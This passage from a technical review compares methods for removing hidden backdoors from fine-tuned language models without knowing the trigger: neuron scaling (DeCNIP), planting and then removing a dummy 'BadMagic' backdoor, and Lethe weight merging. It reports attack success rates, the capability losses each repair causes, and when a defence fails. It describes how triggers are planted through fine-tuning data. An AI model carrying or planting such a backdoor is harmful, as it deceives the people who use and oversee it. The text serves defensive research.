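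The method then looks for neurons whose average activation rises sharply or changes sign when the substitute trigger is present. These make up about 0.1% of the neurons. DeCNIP multiplies their weights by 0.1 rather than deleting them. Across five models and four ways of planting a backdoor, the attack success rate fell from 65% to about 3%, with either the substitute or the original triggers. The weakest result was in Llama-2-7B, where the original triggers still worked 10% of the time.

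The choice of 0.1 is important, as these results for one backdoor in Llama-3.1-8B show. HumanEval is the share of programming problems solved at the first attempt, and MT-Bench is a grade out of 10 that another model, GPT-4o, gives to conversations:

| Neuron weights multiplied by | Attack success rate | HumanEval | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no repair) | 86.5% | 48.9% | 7.9 |
| 0.5 | 15.3% | 48.8% | 7.5 |
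| 0.1 | 1.0% | 47.9% | 7.0 |
| 0.01 | 0.3% | 4.5% | 4.0 |
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.5% | 2.3 |

Deleting the neurons would remove the backdoor but also almost all of the model's programming ability, so they are not specific to the backdoor. The safe range of scaling factors is also narrow and varies between models. Multiplying by 0.25 left the backdoor working on 2% of triggered requests in Llama-3.1-8B but 42% in Qwen3-8B.

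DeCNIP also depends on knowing how often the original trigger works, which its user could not measure because they would not know the trigger. It keeps a substitute trigger only if the substitute works at least 90% as often as the original, so in practice the user would have to guess a threshold.

### Planting a second backdoor and removing it

If different triggers cause harmful compliance through the same internal change, undoing that change for one trigger should also weaken the others. Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, test this idea by planting a backdoor of their own. They first measured what each trigger t does to the activations at a given layer:

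change(t) = average over prompts of (activation with t − activation without t)

For two triggers of the same kind, such as two strings or two writing styles, the activation changes had a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 1.0 in the middle and later layers. For triggers of different kinds, it was often still 0.6 to 0.8. Both triggers lead to harmful answers, which could make the activations similar even if the mechanisms differed. To check this, the researchers used a jailbreak suffix that produced nearly the same answers as the triggers. In this comparison, which used only 16 prompts, the change caused by the suffix was less similar to the triggers' changes than the triggers' changes were to each other. This suggests that similar answers are not the whole explanation.

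The repair first plants a dummy backdoor by fine-tuning the suspect model on 200 harmful requests that contain a known trigger, "BadMagic", and have compliant answers. Another 200 examples, with refusals and no trigger, train the model to keep refusing harmful requests when the trigger is absent. The model then trains on 200 requests that contain "BadMagic" and have refusals as answers, which removes the dummy backdoor. The procedure took less than nine minutes on one graphics processor.

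The table gives averages over three unknown triggers: a random string, a Shakespearean style and a particular sentence structure.

| Model | Attack success rate before | After | MT-Bench before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.9% | 3.4% | 5.2 | 5.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 82.5% | 1.7% | 5.1 | 5.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 73.1% | 0.3% | 4.6 | 4.1 |

Ordinary fine-tuning on refusals was much less effective. In Llama-3.1-8B, the Shakespearean trigger still worked 88% of the time after it.

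These results are impressive, but they do not show that planting the dummy backdoor is necessary. In the Llama model with the random-string backdoor, "BadMagic" already produced harmful compliance on 33% of requests before the researchers planted it as a trigger. Teaching the model to refuse requests containing "BadMagic" might therefore have weakened the unknown backdoor directly. Training the model on the same refusals without first planting the dummy would show how much the dummy contributes. The researchers also counted every answer without a standard refusal phrase as a successful attack, so a model that refused too much would look well repaired.

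The method fails if the defender guesses the wrong behaviour. When the dummy backdoor made the model insult the user and the unknown one made it comply with harmful requests, removing the dummy left the unknown backdoor working on 48% to 84% of triggered requests. Iwahana and colleagues suggest planting several dummies that cover different behaviours, but this would take more compute and might damage the model more.

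### Diluting the backdoor

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Lethe*, do not look for the backdoor inside the model at all. They assume that a customer has given a base model and training data to an outside company, which may have planted a backdoor during fine-tuning. The customer uses about 10% of the data, known to be clean, to fine-tune a second copy of the base model with LoRA. Lethe then merges the two models. Their weights point in nearly the same direction because both come from the same base, so the merging formula is close to a weighted average:

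merged weights ≈ (1 − t) × suspect's weights + t × clean model's weights

With t at 0.5, the merged model contains half of the weight change that produced the backdoor. It also contains half of each model's weight change from the legitimate task, and these two halves should reinforce each other. The method works if, at half strength, the backdoor cannot override the normal answer.

Lethe also adds dictionary definitions of the prompt's main words to the prompt, to draw attention away from the trigger. The definitions contribute little. In one test with GPT2-XL, merging alone cut the attack success rate from 75% to 5%, the definitions alone cut it to 62%, and both together cut it to 4%.

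In a Llama-2 chat model with one of three backdoors, Lethe cut the attack success rate from between 32% and 43% to between 0% and 8%, and accuracy on clean prompts changed by less than three percentage points. Lethe worked less well on a DeepSeek-R1 model with 7 billion weights. It reduced one backdoor's success rate from 75% to 16%. It reduced another's from 5% to zero, but lowered the model's accuracy from 93% to 79%.

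### What each repair requires

None of the four methods needs the trigger in advance, but each requires something else:

| Repair | Trusted base model | Known behaviour | Examples | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head retraining | No | No | A few clean examples and one triggered input | BERT classifiers, and generative models on classification and text generation |
| DeCNIP | No | Yes | 50 harmful and 100 harmless prompts | Generative models |
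| Dummy backdoor | No | Yes | 200 examples of the behaviour and 400 refusals | Generative models |
| Lethe | Yes | No | About 10% of the training data, known to be clean | Generative models on classification and text generation |

DeCNIP and the dummy backdoor had the lowest attack success rates, but mostly on harmful compliance. This behaviour suits them because safety training has already taught the model a clear alternative, refusal. The dummy backdoor also worked against a fixed insult and deliberately wrong maths answers. Neither study tested subtle flaws in code, for which the examples would be harder to write.

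### Forgetting caused by the repair

Repairing a model is another round of fine-tuning or pruning, with the same risk of catastrophic forgetting. All four studies looked for losses. Those on head retraining and Lethe mainly measured accuracy on the tasks used in fine-tuning, so they could have missed damage to other abilities. The other two used more general tests. These are some of the larger losses they found, including some from older repairs that they ran for comparison:

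| Repair | Model | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on safe answers | Qwen2.5-7B | HumanEval | 74.8% | 0.4% |
| Fine-tuning on safe answers | Llama-3.1-8B | HumanEval | 49.0% | 30.9% |
| BEEAR | Llama-3.1-8B | MT-Bench | 5.3 | 1.6 |
| DeCNIP | Qwen2.5-7B | MT-Bench | 8.2 | 7.4 |
| Dummy backdoor | Mistral-7B | GSM8K | 53.5% | 45.5% |

BEEAR trains a model to give safe answers even when something disturbs its activations. In this test, it cut the attack success rate from 84% to 8% but left the model with an MT-Bench score of 1.6, which makes it of little use. Fine-tuning on safe answers shows even more clearly why measuring only the backdoor is not enough. It lowered the attack success rate in Qwen2.5-7B from 68% to 1% but damaged the model. DeCNIP lowered the rate about as far in the same model and kept its HumanEval score at 73.4%.

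The loss also depends on the model. The same fine-tuning lowered Qwen3-8B's HumanEval score by only about eight points. Chance could account for some of the GSM8K drop, which was measured on 200 questions, but Mistral's MT-Bench scores also fell after every dummy-backdoor repair of an already trained model.

These are average scores, so they may understate forgetting. The studies also did not test whether the lost abilities were erased or merely unused. Qwen2.5's programming score fell so far that a change in how the model formats its answers could be partly responsible. If so, a little retraining might restore the score.

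Replaying old examples during the repair could limit forgetting, but the suspect model should not generate those examples. Its text may contain the trigger, so training on it could strengthen the backdoor.

### When to discard the model

An owner who has a trusted base model and clean training data is usually better off discarding the suspect model and fine-tuning again. Lethe needs the same base model and data to train a clean model, which it uses to dilute the suspect model's backdoor. Anyone who can use Lethe should therefore first check whether that clean model, which never contained the backdoor, is good enough on its own.

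Discarding the model is also better when planting the backdoor has already ruined it. In DeCNIP's tests, Gemma-2-9B models with any one of three backdoors solved about 60% of the HumanEval problems, but a model with a fourth backdoor solved only 1.0% before the repair and 1.2% after it. Zhan and colleagues' largest programming agent solved 33.7% of a set of software tasks before they planted the backdoor and 6.7% afterwards. Two further rounds of training did not restore its performance.

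A third case is a model whose failures would be very harmful, such as an agent with access to passwords. Without the real trigger, nobody can measure how often a backdoor still works after a repair, and a low rate on substitute triggers is only indirect evidence that the repair worked. Repair makes more sense when the fine-tuning would be expensive to repeat, the owner knows which behaviour to remove, and tests cover the abilities that matter. The owner can also keep blocking inputs that an activation monitor flags. If the base model might contain the backdoor too, going back to it may not remove the backdoor, and the owner needs a different model.
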